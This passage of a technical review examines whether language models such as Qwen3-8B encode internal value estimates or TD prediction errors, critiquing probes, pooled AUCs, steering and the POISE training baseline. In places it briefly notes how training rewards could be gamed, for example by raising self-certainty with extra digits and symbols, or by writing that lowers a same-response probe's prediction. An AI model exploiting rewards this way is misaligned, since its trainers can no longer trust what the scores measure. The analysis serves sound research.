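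The first version acknowledged that its evidence for dopamine neurons came mainly from case studies and called for quantitative measures. The sampled errors in the current version are a considerable improvement, and the correlations in the table deserve more weight than the individual curves.

Neuron 1517 is also in layer 5 of 48, so it can draw on only five layers of processing of the text so far. That is probably not enough to detect a new logical flaw in the solution to a competition problem. The neuron more likely responds to something easier to recognise, such as the statement of a result or a change to more tentative wording. Such cues can still be informative, because the model used all 48 layers to choose those words.

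Xu and colleagues tested whether neuron 1517 depends on value neurons by zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers. This moved the peaks and troughs in neuron 1517's curve, whereas zeroing a random 20% of coordinates left the curve much the same. They conclude that the two kinds of neuron are closely related. But 20% is about 1,000 coordinates per layer, and in the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing 1% in a single layer cut accuracy by more than half. Zeroing 20% in earlier layers could therefore disturb most of layer 5. To show a specific link, they would need to find that unrelated neurons in the same layer kept their usual curves.

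### Computed error or changing confidence

A coordinate that tracks only the model's current confidence can rise after a good step and fall after a bad one, without the network computing a prediction error. For instance, Jiang and colleagues' value direction drops when Qwen3-8B backtracks, and a fall in confidence is enough to explain the drop.

After the step, confidence stays high if the solution is going well, while the prediction error returns to zero. Neuron 1517's activation fell back after the key conclusion, which supports an error signal, but it would also have fallen back if the neuron responds to the statement of results.

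A direct test would compare paragraphs that end at the same value but start from different ones:

| Value before | Value after | Prediction error | Current confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With enough paragraphs, one could fit the activation $a_t$ to both values at once:

$$a_t = c + \alpha V(s_t) + \beta V(s_{t-1})$$

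A prediction error should give $\beta$ close to $-\alpha$. Current confidence should give $\beta$ close to zero, and a leftover trace of earlier confidence should give $\alpha$ close to zero.

A related test is whether the dopamine neurons help to predict the error after controlling for the present and previous values. The test makes sense if the values come from probes on the hidden states at the two ends of the paragraph. With exact values, the neurons could never help, because the two values determine the error completely. If the neurons add nothing to the two probe readings, an observer can get the same information by subtracting one reading from the other, and there is no reason to think that the network does the subtraction itself.

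The reported correlation can't settle the matter, because confidence alone could produce one of that size. Exact errors average zero from every starting point, so they are uncorrelated with the previous value. It follows that

$$\text{corr}(V(s_t), \delta_t) = \frac{\text{sd}(\delta_t)}{\text{sd}(V(s_t))}$$

If the standard deviation across paragraphs were 0.35 for values and 0.1 for errors, a coordinate that encoded only the current value would correlate with the error at 0.29. The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues use ranks, normalised activations and filtered errors.

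*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes linear probes that predict whether a solution will succeed. Their AUC is already 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any mistake appears in the text. Detection from hidden states beat detection from the text alone by 0.20 in AUC, and the advantage held across nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including some trained by reinforcement learning. But a negative prediction error should appear when a step lowers the chance of success. A signal that precedes the mistake is better described as low confidence, even if it later proves useful for finding mistakes.

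### Choosing between possible next paragraphs

The dopamine probe can guide search. At each step, the model writes four candidates for the next paragraph, the probe scores them, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. On MATH500, Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 72.3% with the probe, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random and 67.3% when the model judged the candidates.

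The probe also worked on problems unlike its training problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on MATH500 raised accuracy on GSM8K to 94.4%, from 90.7% with random choice. Greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, also scored 90.7%. The probe eliminated about 40% of the wrong answers. The log-ratio method, which had done worse than random choice on MATH500, reached 92.8%. These comparisons don't include a majority vote among four complete solutions, which would require the model to generate a similar amount of text.

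Developers often train a separate model to score reasoning steps. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained such models to reduce temporal differences, so that their scores changed more smoothly from step to step. They report improvements of up to 6.6% in choosing among complete solutions and up to 23.7% in tree search, which explores several branches of a solution. The dopamine probe needs much less computation to score steps, because it reads hidden states that the reasoning model has already computed.

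The search results are good evidence that the hidden states distinguish better from worse continuations of the same problem, which a measure of the question's difficulty could not do. They are no help in telling a prediction error from confidence. All four candidates continue the same text, so they share the same previous value:

$$\delta^{(k)} = V(s_t^{(k)}) - V(s_{t-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 4$$

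If both were accurate, a probe for present value would choose the same paragraph as a probe for prediction error, because subtracting the same number from four values doesn't change their order. The search also takes place outside the network, so although it shows that the information is useful to a program, it doesn't show that the model uses it when it reasons alone.

### Llama 3 70B with rewards in the prompt

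A 2024 experiment comes closer to finding a computed error. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B games in which the prompt reported the rewards. For each of the model's layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that matched the TD errors of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each action and corrects it after each step by a fraction of the error.

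In the left-or-right game, the feature that best matched the prediction errors was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. The first of the two choices never earned a reward, so any error after it came from reaching a state with better or worse prospects than expected. The feature jumped at these unexpected states as well as at unexpected rewards. Its jumps at unexpected states are the closest parallel in these experiments to registering a good or bad step in a solution. Q-learning also described Llama's choices better than an otherwise identical algorithm that considered only immediate rewards. Llama 3 8B, which is closer in size to most SimpleRL-Zoo models, played at about chance.

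In a second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents on a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. An agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any other square. Several features in the second half of the network correlated with the agents' TD errors at 0.75 or higher. Switching off four of them, each in a different layer, made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while switching off the least correlated features in the same layers had little effect. Llama also predicted the moves better when the prompt contained the real rewards than when it contained random ones, so it had not just memorised the sequence of moves.

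*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out how a network with fixed weights could do such calculations. It describes a result by Wang et al. for a simplified transformer whose input lists the states visited and the rewards received. Let $\phi_i$ be a vector that describes state $i$, and let $w$ be a set of numbers that turns this vector into an estimated value. With suitable weights, each layer $l$ of the network performs one round of TD learning:

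$$\delta_i = R_{i+1} + \gamma\, V_l(i+1) - V_l(i), \qquad w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \delta_i\, \phi_i$$

Here $V_l(i) = w_l \cdot \phi_i$ is the estimated value of state $i$ at layer $l$, and $\delta_i$ is the prediction error. The trained weights stay the same as $w$ changes from layer to layer, because $w$ exists only in the network's activations. For instance, suppose the prompt describes a single step from a state with $\phi = 1$ to the end of the game, with a reward of 1. If $w$ starts at 0, the first layer computes an error of 1 and sets $w$ to 1. The second layer then computes an error of 0 and leaves $w$ unchanged.

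If every reward in the prompt is 0, every error is also 0 and $w$ never changes. A mathematical chain of thought is similar because it contains no scores. The Llama experiments are therefore evidence that a network can learn values from scores in its prompt, but not that it can recognise values when the prompt contains no scores.

Demircan and colleagues also tested Llama on a task without rewards, and the results suggest another way to misinterpret dopamine neurons. Llama read a random walk through 15 named points, arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next point. TD learning can apply here if the learner predicts how often it will visit each point in future instead of how much reward it will get. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with such a learner's errors, while the highest correlation with simple surprise at the next point was 0.18. Switching off the feature that best matched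 the learner's errors lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

A signal with the form of a TD error may therefore reflect expected text rather than reward. When a model finds the key step in a solution, its chance of success rises, but so does the chance that it will soon write a final answer. Neuron 1517's activity could reflect either change. Researchers could separate the two by examining wrong solutions in which the model reaches a false conclusion and proceeds confidently to an answer. In these solutions, the expected text changes much as it does in a correct solution, but the chance of success falls.

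### What an error could change during reasoning

Dopamine helps animals learn, though the mouse researchers Mesa interviewed stress that other mechanisms contribute too. The dopamine neurons in a SimpleRL-Zoo model have no comparable role in learning, because the model's weights are fixed while it reasons and GRPO doesn't use any estimate computed inside the network.

An internal prediction error could still affect later computation in the same response. In Llama, Demircan and colleagues forced the layer-34 feature to a strongly negative value and found that features in later layers matched both action values and TD errors less well. A mistake in a mathematical solution might similarly lower the network's estimate of the approach that had just failed, making the model less likely to try it again. To test this, researchers could lower the activity of the dopamine neurons during a paragraph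 of sound reasoning and see whether the model abandoned a good approach. Xu and colleagues leave steering these neurons to future work.

Interventions on related signals have had mixed results. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that four attempts to correct solutions using its error signal all failed. In one, replacing hidden states in wrong solutions with those from correct ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that language-model agents' hidden states contained the values of possible actions even when the agents chose a worse one. Steering along the direction that a probe used to read value had little effect. Using the changes in hidden states that naturally accompany changes in value was more successful, and value-guided steering raised the average reward of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in WebShop, a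 simulated online shop, from 0.358 to 0.452. A steering experiment on dopamine neurons might likewise fail if it used only the probe's direction, even if the model does respond to changes in its chance of success.

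## Whether probes read the state of the reasoning or the difficulty of the question

A probe that has learned only how hard a question is can predict success very well across a set of questions, even with no information about how the current attempt is going. Most published AUCs for correctness probes come from tests that can't be used to distinguish such a probe from one that tracks the current attempt. When researchers compare attempts at the same question, the predictions are usually much less accurate.

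### How difficulty alone produces a high AUC

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets nine answers right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. Suppose a score is 1 for every answer to the easy question and 0 for every answer to the hard one. Its AUC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within either question, because all ten answers to a question have the same score.

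The 0.9 is the share of right-wrong answer pairs that the score ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. Ten right answers and ten wrong ones make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right answer belongs to the easy question and the wrong answer to the hard one, so the score ranks them correctly. In one pair the reverse is true, so the score ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18, both answers belong to the same question and tie, which adds 9 and brings the total to 90 out of 100.

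Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a general formula:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. It is 0.18 in the example. With $Q$ questions and equal numbers of attempts at each, $\lambda$ can't exceed $1/Q$. On the 500 problems of MATH500, ranking every same-question pair correctly instead of guessing would therefore raise a probe's pooled AUC by at most 0.001. With one attempt per question, the usual design, $\lambda$ is zero.

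A low AUC within questions is not conclusive either, because attempts at the same question differ in value only after the reasoning has diverged. Suppose that at some point half the attempts have a value of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. A probe whose output matched these values exactly would have an AUC of only 0.60.

### Probes that read only the question

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They added an extra output to a language model and trained it to give the probability that the model knew the answer to a question. The output exists at every token, but they trained it only at the last token of the question. They point out that this probability depends on the model, because different models know different things. But for a given model, it is the same for every attempt at the question.

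*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple probe on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe's direction was the average hidden state at the end of questions the model went on to answer correctly, minus the average for questions it got wrong. Trained on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the probe had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.83 on new questions from the same set. For five of the six models, a classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text did better. So on questions like those the probe was trained on, the models' hidden states offered no clear advantage over the question itself.

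Probes on the hidden states did better than the text classifier on unfamiliar kinds of question. When the task was to name the country a city is in, the probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.73 to 0.88, and the text classifier scored 0.66 to 0.71. This is reasonable evidence that the probe's direction reflects what the particular model knows. But the same probe scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that success at factual recall and mathematical reasoning may correspond to different directions.

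The highest- and lowest-scoring answers are also consistent with the scores measuring question difficulty. In a test on the birth years of notable people, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The models' "I don't know" replies usually scored very low.

In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method that Xu and colleagues later used to find value neurons. They trained a small network to minimise squared TD errors over whole responses, then read its estimate at the end of the question. They called this estimate the difficulty of the question as the model perceives it. They counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts.

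For Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also accepts images, the AUC was 0.94 on the general visual questions of MMBench but 0.67 on GSM8K. Transfer between datasets varied. A probe trained on science questions reached 0.89 on MMBench, while one trained on StrategyQA reached 0.66 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.81 for a probe trained on CommonsenseQA itself. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did no better than chance on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This failure is weak evidence about what the models represent, because the coordinates of two separately trained networks don't correspond, even if both carry the same information.

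The main test of value neurons also used the hidden state at the end of the question. At that point, value and difficulty for the model are the same quantity, so "value neurons" and "perceived difficulty" may describe the same finding.

A network can also represent how difficult people find a question. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and linked the ratings to particular attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. A probe trained to predict the model's success could rely on the same information, even if the model doesn't estimate its own chances of success.

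### Probes that read intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, doubts it and tries again, so one chain of thought can contain several intermediate answers, some right and some wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed for the correctness of these intermediate answers. They split each chain of thought where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked a new approach, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each part and judge whether it was correct. They then trained a probe to predict that judgement from the last hidden state of the part. They tested QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

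The table gives AUCs for one of the fine-tuned models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH transferred well between the two but poorly to logic. The probe trained on logic still ranked mathematical answers fairly well, although its probabilities became much less accurate. The highest AUC in the study, above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, was measured on 104 intermediate answers to only 25 problems.

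The AUCs pool answers from all the problems, although each problem had several answers, which would have allowed comparisons within problems. The MATH test for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 problems, so nearly all the pairs of answers compared in its AUC of 0.84 come from different problems. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether a problem is hard.

Better evidence comes from how the predictions improve within each part of the reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues predicted whether the next intermediate answer would be right, accuracy rose over the first tenth of the paragraphs before it, changed little through most of the middle, and rose again over the last tenth. The question doesn't get easier or harder as an answer approaches, so the late rise suggests that the hidden state has gained information about the answer. But the model's work can also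 reveal how hard the question is, which might explain some of the improvement.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) partly controls for difficulty by testing three models separately on each of MATH's five official difficulty levels. In all fifteen cases, a correctness probe had a higher AUC than the model's own yes-or-no judgement, by 0.02 to 0.19. The probe's advantage therefore doesn't come only from telling easy levels from hard ones. But problems at the same level can still differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model, so this control is much coarser than comparing answers to the same question.

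### Attempts at the same question

Bulut ran a pre-registered test on two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A predictor that used only the model's identity and facts about the question, such as its official difficulty level, topic and length, reached an AUC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens of the attempt, some based on hidden states, raised the AUC to 0.85. The test set had only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate effect remains possible.

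The public data that Bulut analysed are more informative about earlier probes. On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached an AUC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a response. After four tokens, its AUC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. With a new probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem, Bulut found only a small average effect, concentrated in three problems.

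After four tokens, attempts at the same question have hardly diverged, so even their exact values would be nearly equal. The result shows that the 0.849 came from difficulty, but hidden states could still contain information about the attempt later on. Bulut expresses a similar reservation about intermediate answers and larger models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports an AUC of 0.79 at the first reasoning step, which needs the same check because difficulty alone could produce a figure that high.

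*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for a signal later in the response. Looped models pass their hidden states through the same layers several times before choosing a token. The paper compared pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, each cut off before it stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for a predictor that combined token probabilities with facts about the question. Difficulty cannot explain the probe's result, because both responses in a pair answer the same question.

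Two further checks weaken this result. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the last 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%, so the probe may have picked up nothing that the text didn't already reveal. The probe also seemed to respond to how soon an answer was coming. In a second set of 237 pairs, the wrong response usually stated its answer sooner. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where this happened but in only 52% of the others.

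The limit on further tokens also affects measurements of value partway through a solution. Bulut cut off chains of thought at various points and had the model continue each one for up to 1,024 more tokens, plus an allowance for the answer. The success rate sometimes jumped at the point where the remaining work fitted within this limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from only 16 tokens into the reasoning. Of 178 combinations of problem and model, only one met Bulut's criteria for a jump that depended on the reasoning already written rather than on the limit. A probe that tracked how much work remained could therefore predict some changes in measured value without detecting whether the reasoning was sound.

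Zhou and colleagues made the comparison for token certainty, which they calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, not its hidden states. They tested five models, including two from the Qwen3 family, on AIME and graduate-level science questions. For every model and on all four measures, certainty was better at identifying which questions the model tended to answer correctly than at telling right responses from wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, certainty was close to chance at telling right responses from wrong ones on all four measures. Information about the question appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

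The search experiment described in the previous section is stronger evidence than any of the pooled AUCs, because it used Xu and colleagues' dopamine probe to choose among continuations of the same unfinished solution, which kept the question the same. Comparing the probe with a classifier based on the words in each paragraph would show whether hidden states were needed to choose well.

### POISE: a probe in place of the critic

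POISE, a training method from Choi and colleagues, uses a probe of this kind to supply the baseline that the training program subtracts from each reward. The probe replaces GRPO's group average or PPO's critic.

The probe is a linear regression. For Qwen3-4B, it takes the average hidden state over the last ten tokens of the prompt, the average over the last ten tokens of the reasoning, and three averages of token entropy, which measure how uncertain the model was about its next tokens. These make 5,123 numbers in all. The probe's target is not the reward of the response it reads but the average reward of other responses to the same problem:

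$$\hat V_{-i}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separately trained critic the same size as the policy, using five datasets and four models, including GPT-OSS-120B. The probe's predictions correlated better with the actual success rates in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs and had a smaller average error in 16. For Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, the correlation was 0.870 for the probe and 0.676 for the critic.

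However, the comparison favours the probe because this critic's input was only the prompt, while the probe's input also included a finished chain of thought. The table shows how much this extra input matters. The correlations come from a similar test on Qwen3-4B, and the last column gives average accuracy on seven mathematics competitions after training with each version of the baseline.

| Input to the probe | Correlation with success rate | Accuracy after training (%) |
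|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.494 | |
| Prompt hidden states | 0.569 | 47.5 |
| Token entropy | 0.780 | 46.3 |
| Reasoning hidden states | 0.821 | 48.7 |
| Hidden states and entropy together | 0.834 | 50.1 |

When given only the prompt, the probe did worse than the critic. Most of its accuracy comes from the response, and token entropy alone gives nearly the same accuracy as all the inputs combined. The hidden states add useful information, but much of what the probe predicts can be inferred from how uncertain the model was as it wrote.

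### Why the baseline comes from another response

POISE samples two responses to each problem and calculates the baseline for each response from the hidden states and entropy of the other:

$$A_1 = r_1 - g(\phi_2), \qquad A_2 = r_2 - g(\phi_1)$$

Here $g$ is the probe and $\phi_i$ is its inputs from response $i$. The swap is necessary because a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the response used for that update. If a probe perfectly predicted whether its own response was right, it would output 1 for every correct response and 0 for every wrong one, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

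If the baseline comes from an imperfect probe applied to the same response, training effectively maximises $r - g(\phi)$, which rewards the model both for correct answers and for writing that makes the probe predict failure. When Choi and colleagues used such a baseline, accuracy after training was 40.7%, compared with 50.1% for the full method. The drop suggests that the probe's output varies between responses to the same problem, because a baseline that depended only on the problem would have done no harm. But it doesn't show that the output varies with correctness, since it could vary with something else, such as entropy.

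Using only two responses per problem also makes room for more problems. If a batch has $B$ responses with $m$ for each problem, the variance of the update is

$$\frac{W + mD}{B}$$

where $W$ is the variance among responses to the same problem and $D$ is the variance between problems. A larger $m$ can only raise the total. GRPO needs a large group to get an accurate baseline, while POISE can get one from a pair.

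Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO on problems from six fields, including mathematics, code and science. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks. RLOO uses the other response's actual reward as the baseline, so comparing it with POISE isolates the effect of the probe.

| Method | Responses per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 50.2 | 34.8 |
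| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO (a form of GRPO) | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

The differences between methods are small. On the mathematics benchmarks, PPO scored 69.3% and POISE scored 67.7% with Qwen3-4B, while POISE led by 1.8 points with OLMo-3-7B. The critic in this comparison read the unfinished response, unlike the critic in the prediction test.

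POISE is better evidence for an internal estimate about the question than for one about the current point in the reasoning. Choi and colleagues say that the probe learns the value of the prompt and does not verify the reasoning. The reasoning states contribute a lot to the probe's predictions, but it is unclear why. They may reveal how hard the problem turned out to be, or whether this attempt succeeded, which is itself evidence about the problem. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe that detected only whether the attempt succeeded would correlate with them at 0.58. Checking whether the probe scores successful attempts higher than failed attempts at the same problem would help separate these explanations.

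### Confidence as a training reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) used the model's own confidence as the reward. It replaced the checker's score with "self-certainty", which measures how strongly the model's next-token probabilities favour a few options. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as reinforcing responses according to their certainty relative to other responses to the same question.

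This relative comparison discards the information that certainty carries best. Suppose the certainty of response $i$ is $d + e_i$, where $d$ reflects the question and $e_i$ the particular attempt. Subtracting the group average removes $d$ completely:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{(d + e_i) - (d + \bar e)}{\text{std}(e)} = \frac{e_i - \bar e}{\text{std}(e)}$$

Only the differences between attempts remain, and certainty predicts these poorly. Dividing by the standard deviation worsens this problem when all the responses are about equally certain, because it turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages.

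Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how such training could go wrong. On some models, certainty distinguished right responses from wrong ones no better than chance, and two of the four measures sometimes did worse than chance. Certainty was also higher on digits, symbols and punctuation than on ordinary words, so a model could raise its reward by producing more of those tokens without reasoning any better. The reward also would not correct mistakes that the model made confidently.

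Training on confidence can improve accuracy even if the model cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to each question, and the training makes it always give the answer it already gave more often. Its accuracy rises to 100% on questions it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and falls to zero on questions it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. If there are three questions of the first type for every one of the second, average accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, although the model has only become more consistent. A gain from this kind of training is therefore weak evidence for an internal estimate of success.

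## Whether the model acts on its own estimate of success

To find out whether a model uses an estimate of success, researchers have to change the estimate inside the network and see whether the model's behavior changes. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test on Qwen3-8B. Steering the hidden state along a direction they call the value axis clearly changes how often the model backtracks. Their experiments don't show whether the model depends on this axis without steering.

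### Building the value axis

The axis comes from the 300 rule-guessing games described earlier, in which the player has up to five tries at each paragraph. Qwen3-8B read these games but did not play them. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the player's turns in Qwen's style, which let the researchers decide when the player would discover the rule.

After the discovery, the player satisfies the rule at the first attempt on every new paragraph. Jiang and colleagues take the first of these paragraphs and split it at the point where the text meets the rule. If the rule is to include a dash, the tokens before the dash form the group $T_{\text{pre}}$ and those after it form $T_{\text{post}}$. At each layer, the axis is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, averaged over all the conversations $C$:

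$$v = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \left( \frac{1}{|T_{\text{post}}^c|} \sum_{t \in T_{\text{post}}^c} h_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_{\text{pre}}^c|} \sum_{t \in T_{\text{pre}}^c} h_t \right)$$

The user's +1 for this paragraph comes only after it ends, so the axis can't be a direct response to that score. Both groups of tokens also follow the same earlier feedback. At the dash, the player has now done what should earn the reward, so the expected reward rises.

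The researchers tested the axis on 25 rules they hadn't used to construct it. At layers 21 and 22, it distinguished tokens after the crucial point from tokens before it with an AUC above 0.95, so it isn't specific to dashes or any other single rule. But tokens after the crucial point also come later in the paragraph, both in the games used to construct the axis and in this test, so a direction that tracked only position in the paragraph could also score well. One way to check would be to show the model the same paragraph in a game with a different rule, where dashes aren't rewarded.

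Jiang and colleagues also looked at which tokens the direction makes more likely. They interpret Chinese words meaning "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points" as signs of encouragement. However, the two highest-ranked tokens mean "other issues" and "omission", so the list is weak evidence that the direction represents value.

### What the axis tracks in mathematics and code

In new text, the reading on the axis is the cosine similarity between the hidden state and $v$, averaged over the tokens of interest. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve 455 AIME problems, then asked it 100 times per solution whether its answer was correct. The reading just before the reply separated solutions the model mostly called correct from those it mostly called incorrect, with an AUC above 0.75. This AUC measures how well the reading matches the model's stated confidence, not whether the answers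 were correct. The solutions compared also come from different problems, so a signal of problem difficulty could produce the same separation.

The test of backtracking used ten solutions to each problem. A solution counted as backtracking if it contained a phrase such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Let me recheck", and 1,584 of the 4,550 solutions did. About 29% of the backtracking solutions ran past 5,500 tokens, compared with 10% of the rest. The backtracking solutions also had lower readings on average, even among solutions of similar length. Difficulty could again be the reason, because hard problems probably lead to both more backtracking and lower confidence.

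The readings also fell sharply just before the backtracking phrase. Difficulty can't explain this drop, because the problem stays the same throughout a solution. But the model computes the word "Wait" from the hidden state at the previous token, so by layer 21 that state may already encode "Wait" as the next word. A drop that began at the mistake, several lines earlier, would be better evidence that low confidence leads the model to backtrack.

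For code, the researchers compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with altered versions of them. On average, the correct code had higher readings than each of the four kinds of altered code. The gap was largest when they shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations), followed by when they shortened variable names to single letters (0.69). It was smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors.

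This order is some evidence against the view that the axis estimates success, because a bug stops a program from working and renaming variables doesn't. The axis may partly track how orderly or familiar the code looks. But unclear names may often accompany mistakes in real code, so a rough estimate of success could reasonably take them into account.

### Steering toward high and low value

The steering experiments pushed the hidden state along the axis at every token, usually by 25% or 50% of the hidden state's typical length. Steering changed how often Qwen3-8B backtracked, how it rated its partial solutions, and how it wrote code. Steering toward high value made its programs shorter, with fewer comments and type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds), while steering toward low value made the model fill its programs with rambling explanations. Steering at several later layers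 had similar effects.

A direction for terse writing would also reduce comments and interruptions such as "Wait", but it would not explain the changes in the model's predictions of its own success. The axis therefore probably affects something like confidence. It remains unclear whether Qwen3-8B normally uses the axis to decide when to check, or whether the push produces the same behaviour through a mechanism the model seldom uses.

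### Why steering does not show natural reliance

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) gives a clear example of the second possibility. It studies a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that is more active when a question mentions a person or work unfamiliar to the model. Under strong steering with this feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unfamiliar subjects, up from 33%. Setting the feature instead to a high value that it reaches on ordinary questions raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

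Steering a model can require a much larger change to its hidden state than the model makes by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical change in the hidden state during the unsteered task for Qwen, and 26 times as long for Llama. Vectors the same length as the typical change had little effect.

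Pushing a hidden state along the axis by 25% of its length shifts its cosine with the axis by about 0.25. If confident and doubtful passages differ by 0.02, for example, the push is more than ten times the natural difference. The effects on backtracking would be more convincing if they also appeared with pushes no larger than the changes within ordinary solutions.

Pushing the model along a direction, even by a natural amount, tests only whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Che and Li therefore use two tests, installation and removal. For installation, they copy the feature's value from an input that produces the behaviour into a matched input that doesn't. For removal, they copy the value from the second input into the first. They report each effect as a fraction of the natural difference in behaviour between the two inputs.

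| Representation | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction for unknown subjects | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Direction for unknown subjects | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 147 features for verb agreement | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Llama declined to answer questions about unknown subjects about 45 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Setting the direction to its "unknown" value on questions about known subjects produced about 40 of those points, but removing that value on questions about unknown subjects eliminated only about 3. The direction was therefore nearly sufficient to make Llama decline, even though Llama's refusals hardly depended on it at that location. Steering is similar to setting a value in this way, so the results for the value axis would look much the same whether Qwen3-8B relied on the axis heavily or barely at all.

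### What removing the axis would add

Jiang and colleagues report no test in which they removed the axis. One way to do so is to keep the hidden state's component along the axis at its average $\bar q$, so that it no longer varies from token to token:

$$h'_t = h_t + (\bar q - \hat v^\top h_t)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the axis scaled to length 1. If the model uses the axis to decide when to check, this edit should make its checks less well timed, not simply more or less frequent. Suppose a model makes a mistake in a fifth of its steps, and backtracks after 40% of mistakes and 10% of sound steps. The table shows invented results for each edit.

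| Condition | Backtracks after a mistake | Backtracks after a sound step |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40% | 10% |
| Push toward high value | 20% | 5% |
| Axis fixed, model relies on it | 16% | 16% |
| Axis fixed, model doesn't rely on it | 40% | 10% |

The push halves both rates, so the model remains four times as likely to backtrack after a mistake. If the model relies entirely on the axis, holding the value along it constant removes this difference.

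Removing the axis in one place might miss copies of the information elsewhere in the network. Che and Li found that zeroing a direction linked to refusals at one layer and token lowered the refusal rate by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered the rate by 45 points. Removal can also do general damage, as zeroing value neurons may have done, so the timing of the checks would be more informative than accuracy.

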